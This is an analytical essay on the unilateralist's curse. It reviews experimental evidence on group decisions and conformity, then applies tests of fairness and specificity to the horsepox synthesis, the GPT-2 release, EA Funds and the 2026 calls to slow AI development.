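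Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put students on juries of three and six. Each juror privately saw a coloured ball that correctly indicated guilt or innocence 70% of the time. A juror whose ball suggests innocence should sometimes vote to convict anyway, since a vote to acquit matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. In the model of Feddersen and Pesendorfer, the best rate is 31% in a jury of three and 65% in a jury of six. The students voted this way about 36% and 48% of the time, so they adjusted to the larger jury much less than the model recommends.

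The table shows what these rates imply for a jury of six if jurors whose ball suggests guilt always vote to convict. The figures are calculated from the rates, not counted from actual verdicts.

| How jurors with an "innocent" ball vote | Guilty defendants acquitted | Innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Always to acquit | 88% | 0.1% |
| To convict 48% of the time, as the students did | 64% | 6.5% |
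| To convict 65% of the time, the best shared rate | 49% | 19% |

Acquitting a guilty defendant corresponds to taking a harmful step alone. On these figures, the students removed about three fifths of the excess. They also convicted fewer innocent defendants than the theory predicts. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer expected. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, likewise reports that jurors vote against their own evidence, but generally less than the theory predicts.

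The students may have voted as they did without reasoning about the case in which their vote is decisive. A juror might vote to convict simply to avoid being the one person who frees the defendant. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, raised this objection and designed an experiment with 237 participants at New York University to rule it out.

A computer draws a ball from a jar that holds, for example, seven red balls and three blue. The participant votes for a colour without seeing the ball, alongside two computers that have seen it, and wins $2 if the majority names the right colour. The participant knows that both computers always vote red when the ball is red, and that each votes blue 90% of the time when it is blue.

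The right vote is always blue, whatever is in the jar. If the ball is red, the computers have already won the round. The participant's vote matters only when the computers disagree, which they can do only when the ball is blue. Working this out takes no arithmetic, but most people's first thought is to vote red, since most of the balls are red.

After 40 rounds, only 19% of participants who got no feedback were voting this way consistently, compared with 47% of those who saw the result of each round. Hints about when a vote matters made almost no difference. A full written explanation raised the shares to 57% and 62%, though many people who followed the worked example went wrong again once the colours were swapped.

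Other participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and 78% of them voted correctly when the computers disagreed, so most could draw the right conclusion from a disagreement they had seen. But when Esponda and Vespa asked the same people to advise someone who would have to vote without seeing the computers' votes, only 21% gave the right advice.

Small stakes don't explain the failure. In the round just described, voting red instead of blue cost only about 11 cents on average, but the people who saw the votes first had just as little at stake, and most of them got it right.

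The result counts against asking a dissenter to imagine that everyone else has held back. Most participants failed at this kind of reasoning unaided, and about four in ten still failed after reading a full explanation. Someone invoking the curse who can say what the other laboratories actually decided, and why, gives the dissenter information that most people can use.

Ward's results in *Essays in Experimental Economics* are more favourable. Many of his subjects voted as though they understood the decisive case in several versions of the jury game, but they largely failed to do so in another, perhaps because the other jurors' strategies were hard to interpret. Whether people make the correction seems to depend a good deal on how the problem is presented.

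### Oil companies and company buyers

People with money and experience can do much better. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studied bids made between 1954 and 1970 for the right to drill on 1,260 tracts of seabed off Texas and Louisiana. It compared the bids with the value of the oil and gas that the winners eventually produced.

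The average winning bid was $6.2 million in 1982 dollars, for a tract worth $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties. Winning suggests that other bidders thought the tract was worth less. A company that ignored this would have bid more, and the data rule out a model in which companies did so. Where more than six large companies were potential bidders, the bids were consistent with companies fully correcting for it. There was some overbidding on less contested tracts, which Hendricks and colleagues attribute to companies overestimating what the tracts were worth.

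These companies had advantages that few dissenters have. Each of the twelve main bidders bid on more than 160 tracts, at least 13% of the total. The winner later learned from drilling whether it had paid too much, and a bad bid cost millions. The companies also paid for seismic surveys and employed people to interpret them. A laboratory with a dangerous finding gets little practice of this kind, and if it withholds the finding, it may never learn whether it was right.

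The same mistake that makes inexperienced people act too readily can also make them too timid. In *The Loser's Curse* (1994), Charles Holt and Roger Sherman had people make an offer for a company whose value only the seller knew. The company was always worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller. A computer played the seller and accepted any offer that at least matched the company's value to the seller.

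A careful buyer works out what the company would be worth if the seller accepted, while a naive buyer uses the average value of all the companies on offer, including those whose sellers would refuse. The naive buyer therefore makes two errors with opposite effects. They overrate the companies that a given offer would win, which makes high offers look too attractive. They also miss that a higher offer would bring in better companies, which makes raising the offer look less worthwhile than it is.

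The range of possible values determines which error dominates. *Cursed Rationalizability* reanalyses the experiment and gives the predicted offers for three versions of it.

| Value to the seller | Best offer | Naive offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 |

The participants' offers followed the naive column. They overbid in the first version and underbid in the last, both times by somewhat more than predicted for naive buyers. Either mistake costs a naive buyer about 14% of the expected profit. In the middle version the errors cancel, so an observer could not tell that the buyers were reasoning badly.

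Someone who invokes the unilateralist's curse can't cite people's general susceptibility to the winner's curse as proof that a particular dissenter is overconfident, because people who neglect what others' choices reveal may act too much or too little, depending on the problem. This neglect leads to too much action when any one person can act alone and to too many vetoes when any one person can block, but the direction of the error follows from who can decide alone.

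*Cursed Rationalizability* also describes a version in which Gary Charness and Dan Levin replaced the seller with a card that the buyer turned over. People still overbid, so the difficulty isn't only in understanding other people. The mistake largely disappeared when the experimenters presented a simplified version as a choice between lotteries, with the chances and payoffs of each offer written down. Someone who invokes the curse could similarly write out what would follow from publishing or withholding if the others are right, and if they are wrong.

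Lewis and colleagues tested the unilateralist's curse itself, in eight main experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were members of the public playing games for money. Others were elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers, who said what they would do in imagined cases from their own fields. Participants usually acted too readily. Including professionals partly addresses the worry about student samples, but a doctor who describes what she would do risks neither a patient nor her job. The experiments measured when people act, so they don't show what happens when somebody cites the curse to a dissenter, or whether doing so improves the decision.

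### Giving way to a unanimous group

Hornbein complained that people already conform too much. The best-known evidence for this comes from Solomon Asch, a psychologist who asked American college students to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), he reported results for 123 students. Each sat in a group whose other members were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer aloud on twelve of eighteen trials. On those trials the students answered wrongly about 37% of the time, compared with less than 1% for people who judged the lines alone.

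Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 participants in Switzerland, about seventy years after the original. They reported in *The Power of Social Influence* (2023) that people were wrong 33% of the time. Small payments for correct answers reduced this to 25%. When the group gave its views on political statements instead of judging lines, participants went along with it 38% of the time.

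Most answers in these experiments were still correct, and about a quarter of Asch's students never gave way. The task was also unusual, because everyone else in the room was plainly wrong about something anyone could see, and the participants had no reason to expect a trick. But when several colleagues disagree with someone about how dangerous a virus is, their disagreement is real evidence, and changing one's mind may be sensible.

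The experiments bear more directly on what people say than on what they do. Bostrom and colleagues want dissenters to comply in action while still thinking for themselves and arguing their case. Asch's students stopped reporting what they saw, even though nobody had asked them to stop. Suppose three of the fifteen people with lights saw red, and each goes along with the rest a third of the time, as participants did in the Swiss replication. All three would speak up only about 30% of the time. A group that relies on dissenters to speak up will often undercount them, and anyone who cites the group's agreement as evidence will overstate its strength.

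People here look, form a view and then conceal it, unlike the followers of the copied leader described earlier, who never look at their own lights. The group could therefore still recover the information by asking in a different way. Asch found that errors fell sharply when participants wrote their answers privately, and fell to about a quarter of the usual rate when one other person in the room gave the right answer.

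Some people conform even when they have nobody to please. In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, a sizeable minority of those who voted wrongly chose the colour that the computers were more likely to choose. These participants seem to have treated agreement as a goal in itself, even though following the computers' likely votes could only lose them money.

The evidence gives some support to the offset argument, that existing pressure may already supply the caution needed to counter the curse, but it doesn't show how much caution that pressure supplies. Someone who speaks up too rarely in meetings can still act too often when alone, where the pressure to agree is much weaker. For example, a student who won't contradict eight people to their faces might still post a file on the internet. Lewis and colleagues found too much action in this sort of situation, where people decide separately.

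### Facts that only one member knows

Even if every dissenter speaks, the others may not use what they hear. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, group tasks in which members can find the best answer only by sharing what each of them alone knows.

Suppose there are three arguments against publishing a finding and eight in favour. All four members of a committee know the three arguments against, and each also knows two of the arguments in favour that no other member knows. Each member judges their own evidence fairly, counts three arguments against and two in favour, and opposes publication. The committee therefore votes unanimously against publishing, although its members together know more arguments for it than against it.

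Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a method for testing whether groups pool what their members know separately in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three invented candidates, one of whom had the most good qualities. When everyone read all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When Stasser and Titus divided the information so that no member could see all of that candidate's good qualities, fewer than a quarter did. The groups could have assembled the full information by talking, but they mostly discussed what everyone already knew.

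Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the facts that only one member held. Groups that mentioned a higher proportion of the unshared facts made better decisions, and it made no difference whether they met in person or by computer.

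This is strong evidence that groups neglect information only one member has when it should change their decision. It can't show how often real disputes are like that, because the experimenters designed every task so that the shared facts supported the wrong choice. If the shared facts usually support the right choice, a group that ignores its dissenters will usually be right and will have no occasion to notice when it was wrong.

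Student groups may also be a poor guide to a scientific committee. The students had just met and had no reason to think that one of them knew more about the candidates than another. Colleagues who have worked together for years know who the virologist is and may turn to her first. On the other hand, nobody in these experiments could lose a job, a grant or a friend by bringing up an awkward fact. Nobody had reason to doubt the facts either, since they came from the experimenters. A dissenter's colleagues have to decide whether to believe an awkward fact as well as whether to discuss it.

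Some organisations try to make up for missing dissent by appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this with real disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups that included someone who actually held a minority view produced more and better solutions to a problem than groups with a devil's advocate. This held for all three kinds of devil's advocate they tried, including one who was known to hold the position he argued for.

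*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three chose a job candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often than groups whose members agreed, even when no member had initially favoured that candidate. Disagreement made groups talk for longer and share more of what they knew. A dissenter who turns out to be wrong may therefore still improve the decision.

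A devil's advocate also can't stand in for the dissenter under the hearing test. Someone appointed by the four cautious laboratories could argue skillfully for publication and still not know about the old journal article. Anyone who invokes the curse and says the group has "considered the other side" should be able to say whether the group heard from someone who held that view.

### Signs of a real hearing

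A dissenter usually can't know what the people deciding are thinking, but these experiments suggest signs to look for in how they decide. The simplest is the order of events. If members write down their views before the leader speaks and before they see one another's, the group avoids most of the pressure that Asch measured. They can then read all the answers together, which gives them actual judgements to reason from, as the more successful participants in the voting experiment had. If the leader opens the meeting by explaining why publication would be reckless, the dissenter can learn very little from later agreement.

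Somebody should also ask each person what they know that the others may not. In the hidden-profile studies, groups that shared a larger proportion of such facts made better decisions. A chair who asks only "does anyone disagree?" invites people to state their conclusions but not the facts behind them.

Written answers are useful because faking them takes some work. If the fifth laboratory reports that the method is already in print, the others should say in their reply whether they found the article and whether they think its method works. A reply that would fit any submission, such as a statement that the group takes the benefits seriously but remains concerned, is a sign that nobody examined this one.

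The last part of the test, whether a hearing could change the decision, is the hardest to observe in a single case. A record of earlier cases helps if it is long enough. Suppose a fair panel would change its mind in one case out of ten. The chance that it changes nothing in three cases is 73%, so three refusals are little evidence that a panel is unfair. The chance that it changes nothing in forty cases is about 1.5%. But nobody knows what the right rate is, and it might be low for a good reason, such as only people with weak cases bothering to appeal. A panel with a reputation for never listening may also stop hearing from people with strong cases.

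Hearing dissent may change the mind of either the dissenter or the group. Connor Leahy, whose plan to release his own copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 model is among the disputes considered below, dropped the plan after talking with people who opposed it. A hearing that persuades the dissenter is as successful as one that persuades the group, provided the group was equally open to persuasion.

None of this requires a large procedure. Two researchers can exchange views by email in an afternoon. This takes longer than a vote, and when a mistake would be easy to undo, running a trial may settle the question faster than discussing it.

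### When the information is dangerous to share

In a dispute over publishing a dangerous finding, the dissenter may be unable to argue for publication without revealing the finding. Whoever invokes the curse can have the same difficulty. The four cautious laboratories might know exactly how someone could turn the finding into a weapon, and have good reason not to tell the fifth. From outside, they would look just like a group that has no good reason for restraint and won't admit it.

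A trusted third party can help with both problems. Each side explains its reasons in confidence to a reviewer, who tells the other side whether the claims are sound without revealing the details. The reviewer could tell the fifth laboratory that the others have identified a specific and plausible route to a weapon, or that they have only a general unease. Either answer would be very useful to a dissenter who had been told that the reasons were secret.

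Confidential review meets the hearing test if the reviewer sees the finding itself, is competent to judge it, and can change the outcome. A reviewer who sees only the invoker's summary can't discover what the invoker missed. The review also fails the test if the invoker can ignore a report that favours the dissenter.

A larger panel of reviewers makes fewer mistakes but is more likely to leak. Suppose that half of all findings are worth +1 to publish and half −1, that each reviewer is right 84% of the time, and that they decide by majority. The best panel has seven members if each has a 1% chance of leaking the finding, and three if the chance is 5%. Three reviewers still do better than one, so secrecy is a reason to keep a hearing small but, in this example, not to leave the judgement to one person.

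A review of flu research shows that hearing from dissenters can change a decision, though people may still dispute whether the hearing was fair. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that two teams remove their methods from papers on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. The following March the board met both teams in private and read revised versions of the papers. It then unanimously supported publishing one in full, and supported publishing the other by twelve votes to six. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. A hearing can be unfair to either side if the other chooses what the reviewers see.

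Choosing the reviewer raises the same difficulty. If the fifth laboratory can approach up to five reviewers until one approves, it will get approval for 58% of harmful findings, the same share as if five laboratories were each free to publish. Similarly, the cautious laboratories will block 58% of good findings if they can keep asking until a reviewer objects. Both sides should therefore agree on the reviewers before anyone has read the finding, and accept their answer.

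## The tests applied to recorded disputes

Both a principled invoker and a gatekeeper could say "This is too risky for one person to decide." The *specificity test* is whether the invoker can name the harm they expect, the other people who could take the same step, and what would make them withdraw the objection. Each answer gives the dissenter something to check. The four cautious laboratories would fail the test if they said only that publication would be irresponsible.

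This test is a rough guide to motives, because a gatekeeper can pass it by inventing a detailed danger and an honest expert can fail it when the details are too dangerous to share. It is more useful for finding out whether a warning is wrong.

In three of the four disputes below, somebody cited the unilateralist's curse by name. The fourth, over the pace of AI development in 2026, involves a similar appeal to restraint. The same questions about fit, reversibility, cost, consistency, hearing and specificity apply to each, though there isn't always enough evidence to answer them.

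### The horsepox synthesis

Horsepox is a relative of the smallpox virus that doesn't cause disease in people. By the summer of 2016, the virologists David Evans and Ryan Noyce had made horsepox in their Canadian laboratory with money from an American company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals. Evans first discussed the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting that November, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Tonix announced it in March 2017, and the journal PLOS One published the study in January 2018, after two leading journals had rejected it.

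A month later Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the curse. He worried about what could follow if one scientist in a hundred pursued research that should be left alone. The worry is reasonable under the model, because if each of a hundred scientists has a 1% chance of making such a mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

The researchers argued in their defence that horsepox might make a better smallpox vaccine. Genetic and historical evidence suggests that the original vaccines may have come from horses, and governments have to replenish their vaccine stocks from time to time. Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research* also reports the researchers' argument that a horsepox vaccine could have fewer side effects because the virus replicates more slowly.

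Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox-based smallpox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. He weighed these doubtful benefits against the risk that the research could help someone recreate smallpox. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall had already argued, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, that making viruses of this family would remain difficult even after publication, too difficult for some of the people who might want to misuse them.

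The critics met the specificity test by naming a harm, so their opponents could argue about how likely it was. Lewis's hundred scientists are an illustration and do not show how many teams had the skill, the money and a reason to make horsepox. If the work was as difficult as DiEuliis and colleagues thought, few teams could have done it, so the curse itself gave little reason for extra caution. The danger of helping someone recreate smallpox would have been a reason to hesitate even if only Evans's team could have done the work.

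The case also departs from the model because the participants had motives besides the common good. Tonix hoped to develop a product, and DiEuliis and colleagues note that American law offered companies incentives to develop treatments against such threats.

The people involved had also not pooled what they knew. Seth Lederman of Tonix said that a main reason for the synthesis was the belief that no natural sample was available for vaccine research. Asked whether he would have been interested in the synthesis had he known he could obtain one, he answered "No". Yet the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a sample, and KPBS (2018) reported that Evans had tracked it down in 2014. Another reason for making the virus themselves was that the researchers would be free to use it commercially, so the project might have gone ahead anyway. But by Lederman's own account, learning what Evans,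 his research partner, already knew could have changed his mind without any appeal to the curse.

The experiment and its publication were separate decisions, and nobody could undo either by the time Lewis wrote. After the 2017 announcement, the experiment's success was public, so the journals could decide only whether to publish the details. A team that submits to one journal after another has several chances to get a harmful paper accepted. But the two rejections are evidence of danger only if the editors were worried about misuse, and leading journals reject most papers for ordinary reasons.

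The cost-sharing test helps little here. Koblentz worked at a school of public policy and had no pox experiments to give up, so his advice required no sacrifice from him, but that is not a sign of gatekeeping. His consistency is easier to judge. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. In *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, Koblentz (2020) complained that almost nobody seemed to care, although several biosecurity experts and the Washington Post's editorial board had objected to the earlier horsepox work.

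Koblentz applied the same standard twice, but most other critics appear not to have. They may have thought a second synthesis added less risk than the first, or they may have lost interest. Because they were silent, Tonix had little reason to expect objections to a third.

Evans got a hearing, since he could defend his work in public and other scientists took his arguments seriously. The people who might have objected had less opportunity to be heard. If he first discussed the experiment outside his team at the World Health Organization meeting, they heard about it only when the virus already existed.

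### GPT-2 and its copies

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model.

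CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a deliberate attempt to attract media attention, and thought it made the work harder to verify. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* quotes the researcher Zachary Lipton, who thought the most remarkable thing about the controversy was "how *unremarkable*" the technology was. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay published the day after the announcement, made the case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

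OpenAI's later releases count somewhat against the charge. It published a medium-sized version in May and, according to MIT Technology Review (2019), one about half the size of the full model in August. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) that it would probably publish the full model within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or misuse of the version already released changed the plan. It published the full model in November. A company that wanted only to keep control of GPT-2 would not have done so, but the releases don't rule out a publicity motive, because OpenAI had already received the publicity by then.

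OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* also gave reasons that outsiders could examine. In a survey, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Another group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI met the part of the specificity test that invokers most easily avoid, because it said in advance what could change its plan and then reported what it had found.

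In June 2019, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied it. According to his account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the work, and Google provided most of the computing power free. He said he would publish his copy on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

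Leahy spent an hour talking with three OpenAI employees, who told him more about the possible dangers and how much they had discussed the decision, but he still wasn't convinced. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, then persuaded him to consider future systems as well as GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then.

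Leahy kept his copy private. He said he still stood by most of his original argument, and that perhaps a majority of the people who had written to him supported publication. He had complied while continuing to disagree, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but he had not deferred to a majority. A LessWrong member praised the episode as an example of how to escape the curse.

Others on the site were less sure that arguments had persuaded him. One thought Leahy had changed his mind because important people had treated him with respect. The member who had praised him replied that Leahy had not changed his decision after an hour with OpenAI, the most prestigious of the people he spoke to. Both may be partly right, since people often need to feel respected before they will listen to an argument. Another commenter thought Leahy should have approached OpenAI privately before setting a public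 deadline, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy without the public announcement. Leahy got a hearing partly because he was able to act, so a dissenter who can't act may not get one.

His decision probably prevented very little harm. In *Addendum*, he reported that his copy was much weaker than the original. On one standard test, where lower scores are better, it scored 43.79 to OpenAI's 18.67. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already published, though it might have saved someone else some work. He described his decision as mostly symbolic.

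The argument that persuaded Leahy is also hard to limit. If researchers should hold back whenever a colleague has a safety concern, even a mistaken one, the most worried colleague can delay anything, as in the blocking case. The argument would have applied equally to a harmless model, so by itself it fails the specificity test, even though Shlegeris had no evident interest in keeping GPT-2 secret.

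Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models soon published a copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how the students had reproduced many of GPT-2's results with about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that withholding the model offered little protection because so many others could do the same, and that publishing it would help people detect machine-written text. They said they had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about technical details, without success. Leahy, by contrast, had got an hour of OpenAI's time. The students weren't asking OpenAI to debate publication, so this doesn't prove they were denied a fair hearing, but OpenAI missed a chance to learn about their plans.

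*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, says OpenAI consulted more widely. The company worked on publication rules with the Partnership on AI, an organisation that seeks views from across the field, and spoke about GPT-2 at workshops and to Congress. This shows that many people had a chance to comment, but not how far their comments could have changed OpenAI's plan.

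This dispute fits the model best of the four. Several groups could publish a copy, most of them presumably wanted AI to do more good than harm, and the most optimistic group decided when a copy became public. Suppose ten other groups could have reproduced GPT-2, and each had a 10% chance of publishing it within six months. The chance that at least one would do so is 65%, however careful Leahy was. In such a case, one person's restraint achieves little unless the others also hold back. Google may have had more influence than any of the researchers, because it had provided the computing power for both Leahy's copy and the students'.

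Later experience suggests that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. Jack Clark, who helped make the decision at OpenAI, wrote about it five years later in his newsletter *Import AI*. He said that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that the effects so far had been less serious than he expected. OpenAI hadn't predicted the most disruptive use, filling the internet with low-quality writing to make money.

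Clark also thought OpenAI should have done more experiments to support its warnings. OpenAI had tested how convincing people found GPT-2's news articles, but it had no comparable evidence that the model could impersonate someone online. Someone who invokes the curse can therefore identify the right harm and still be wrong about when it will happen and how bad it will be. A specific warning should include both the timing and the severity, because a danger that is five years away may not justify withholding something today.

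He suspected that a simple release would have led to fewer copies, since some researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This can't be tested, but Gokaslan and colleagues do say they made a copy because OpenAI refused to publish. The price of copying the model was also falling too quickly for anyone to control access to it for long. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 to $100,000 in 2019 and a few hundred dollars by 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 figure at about $20.

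OpenAI's warning looks mostly like principled restraint about a danger it overestimated. The company restricted its own work, said what could change the plan, and eventually published. How much it gave up is harder to assess, because keeping a model private also means keeping sole use of it.

### Many donors or one fund

In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the effective altruism movement, launched EA Funds. Donors could give to a fund and let its manager choose which projects to support. Members of the movement soon debated online whether this would concentrate too many decisions in a few hands, particularly because most of the managers had connections with Open Philanthropy.

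One participant, who wrote as though able to change how the funds worked, cited the curse in favour of central funds. The more funders there are, the more likely a bad project is to get money from one of them. But the participant accepted that a central fund could become a single point of failure. Someone who raised money for projects had pointed out that if the fund's managers turned him down by mistake, he would have no other donors to approach.

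Another participant replied that the curse doesn't apply to donations. In the model, each person either acts or doesn't, and once one person has acted, a second adds nothing by doing the same. Donors give different amounts, and several may need to support the same project. They could as easily give too little in total as too much.

This is right about many projects, but not about those that need broad support, which already face something like a vote. Suppose that ten donors each have a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If any one of them can pay for the whole project, it goes ahead 82% of the time. If it needs money from three of them, it goes ahead about 20% of the time, only slightly more often than if one central fund with the same chance of error decided.

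It also matters whether a bad project is harmful or merely useless. A donor who thinks a project is harmful can refuse to support it, but can't make a negative donation to cancel out somebody else's. Another participant pointed out that if 99% of people think a project is useless and 1% think it useful, the majority has no reason to stop it, as they would if they thought it would do damage.

A defender of the comparison offered a different kind of example, in which one project clearly does one unit of good per dollar and a hundred others each do a tenth as much but are hard to judge. If a typical error makes an estimate about 2.7 times too high or too low, a donor will rate at least one of the hundred above the best project about two thirds of the time. If ten donors combined their independent estimates, they would almost never make this mistake.

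The critic answered that this is the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency to overestimate the value of whichever option looks best. A donor would make this mistake just as often if no other donors existed, and so would a central fund whose manager relied on a single opinion. In the dispute over central funding, the example supports sharing judgements, which ten independent donors could do without giving anyone control of their money.

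Participants suggested that managers with different views could rank proposals together and publish their disagreements, or that each could have three vetoes a year. Donors could also form a league whose members could collectively veto one another's donations. Someone objected that vetoes create their own version of the curse, as in the blocking case. The limit of three a year would help, since managers would have to save their vetoes for the grants that worried them most.

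The discussion passes the hearing test in one respect, because people on both sides stated their reasons and answered objections in public. It went less well when one participant asked another whether they had "even read" Bostrom's paper, and the other lost interest in replying. The exchange doesn't show whether it changed how the funds made grants.

The person who invoked the curse fails the specificity test because they named no harmful project that independent donors had supported or that a fund would have stopped. When participants discussed whether Silicon Valley's many investors support too many bad companies, one noticed that everyone kept giving the same example, a company that sold an expensive juicer. That company wasted its investors' money, which is not the kind of harm people invoke the curse to prevent.

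Whoever runs a central fund gains influence when donors stop choosing for themselves, so the cost-sharing test gives some reason for suspicion. But giving through the funds was voluntary, and the person who invoked the curse had raised the main objection to centralisation unprompted. This looks more like an honest argument applied too broadly than an attempt to keep control.

Later events give some support to people who feared too little action. The Centre for Effective Altruism kept the funds running after a three-month trial. A member later complained about how much of the donated money remained unallocated, and in *EA Funds* the Centre admitted that it had not always given the project the resources it needed. A hundred independent donors might have supported some bad projects, but they probably would not all have been slow at the same time.

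### Calls to slow AI development in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to control the pace and promised to match that commitment.

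These proposals don't depend on the unilateralist's curse, which describes only part of the problem. AI companies also compete for customers and prestige, and a company that expects a rival to go ahead may hurry even if it thinks both should wait. Correcting its estimate of the danger would not remove that pressure, but an agreement binding its rivals might.

Anthropic's record makes the cost-sharing test difficult to apply. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Seven months later, its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

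One can defend this as consistent. If a careful company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. In the earlier example of five nations, a country may reasonably agree to abide by a vote only if the others do too. But someone who makes a promise on that condition gives up nothing until the others join, so the promise is weaker evidence of sincerity than Berg's decision to stop his own experiment while others could still overtake him.

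Anthropic did make some sacrifices alone. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Outside evaluators may also find faults that the company would have preferred to keep private. A sceptic would most want to see Anthropic give up its place among the leading developers, and neither of these sacrifices goes that far.

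People suspect established companies of protecting themselves because of what those companies could gain. A general slowdown would keep the current leaders ahead, and rules that large companies can afford to follow may keep smaller ones out. These possible gains are a reason to look closely at who writes the rules, but they do not prove intent. A company can profit from a restriction that is also justified, as bootleggers did from bans on Sunday liquor sales.

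Other critics have made nearly the opposite complaint. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, about an earlier essay by Amodei, found his proposals far too mild for the catastrophes he described. To prevent people from losing control of AI, for instance, he wanted to begin with laws requiring companies to be more open. Such mild rules would do little to shut out a competitor, but they would also put little burden on Anthropic, so his support for them doesn't settle whether the company's motives are good.

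Clark was working for Anthropic when he looked back at GPT-2 in an essay that warns about appeals of this kind. He wrote that governments seldom give up powers, and that he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or pause AI development worldwide. But he also accepted that strict rules might become necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected. A dissenter can fairly ask what has changed since he wrote this in 2024, though one employee's view then doesn't make his company inconsistent in 2026, especially after two years of rapid progress.

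Not everyone in the industry agreed with Amodei. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his own company's decision to delay a model. Zuckerberg can easily make himself heard, but the hearing test is harder to pass for small developers and people who publish open models, who would also have to live with any agreement. To pass the specificity test as well, companies calling for a slower pace would have to tell these developers and publishers what evidence would allow the pace to increase again.

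### The four disputes compared

The table sets the disputes against the tests. "Silent" means that the public record described above doesn't answer the question.

| Test | Horsepox | GPT-2 | EA Funds | AI slowdown, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the curse fit? | Partly. Few teams could act, and one company hoped to profit | Well. Several groups could publish a copy | Only for harmful projects that one donor can fund | Partly. Competition also sets the pace |
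| Could people undo the step? | No, neither the discovery nor its publication | No, once copies were public | They could stop funding, but not recover every loss | It depends. Companies can stop training, but can't recall published models |
| Did the invoker bear a cost? | Koblentz had little to give up | Unclear. OpenAI delayed publication but gained attention | Doubtful. Central managers gained influence | Some, but Anthropic had dropped a stronger pledge |
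| Was the invoker consistent? | Koblentz was. Many other critics ignored the second synthesis | Mostly. OpenAI restricted its own model first | Silent | Disputed |
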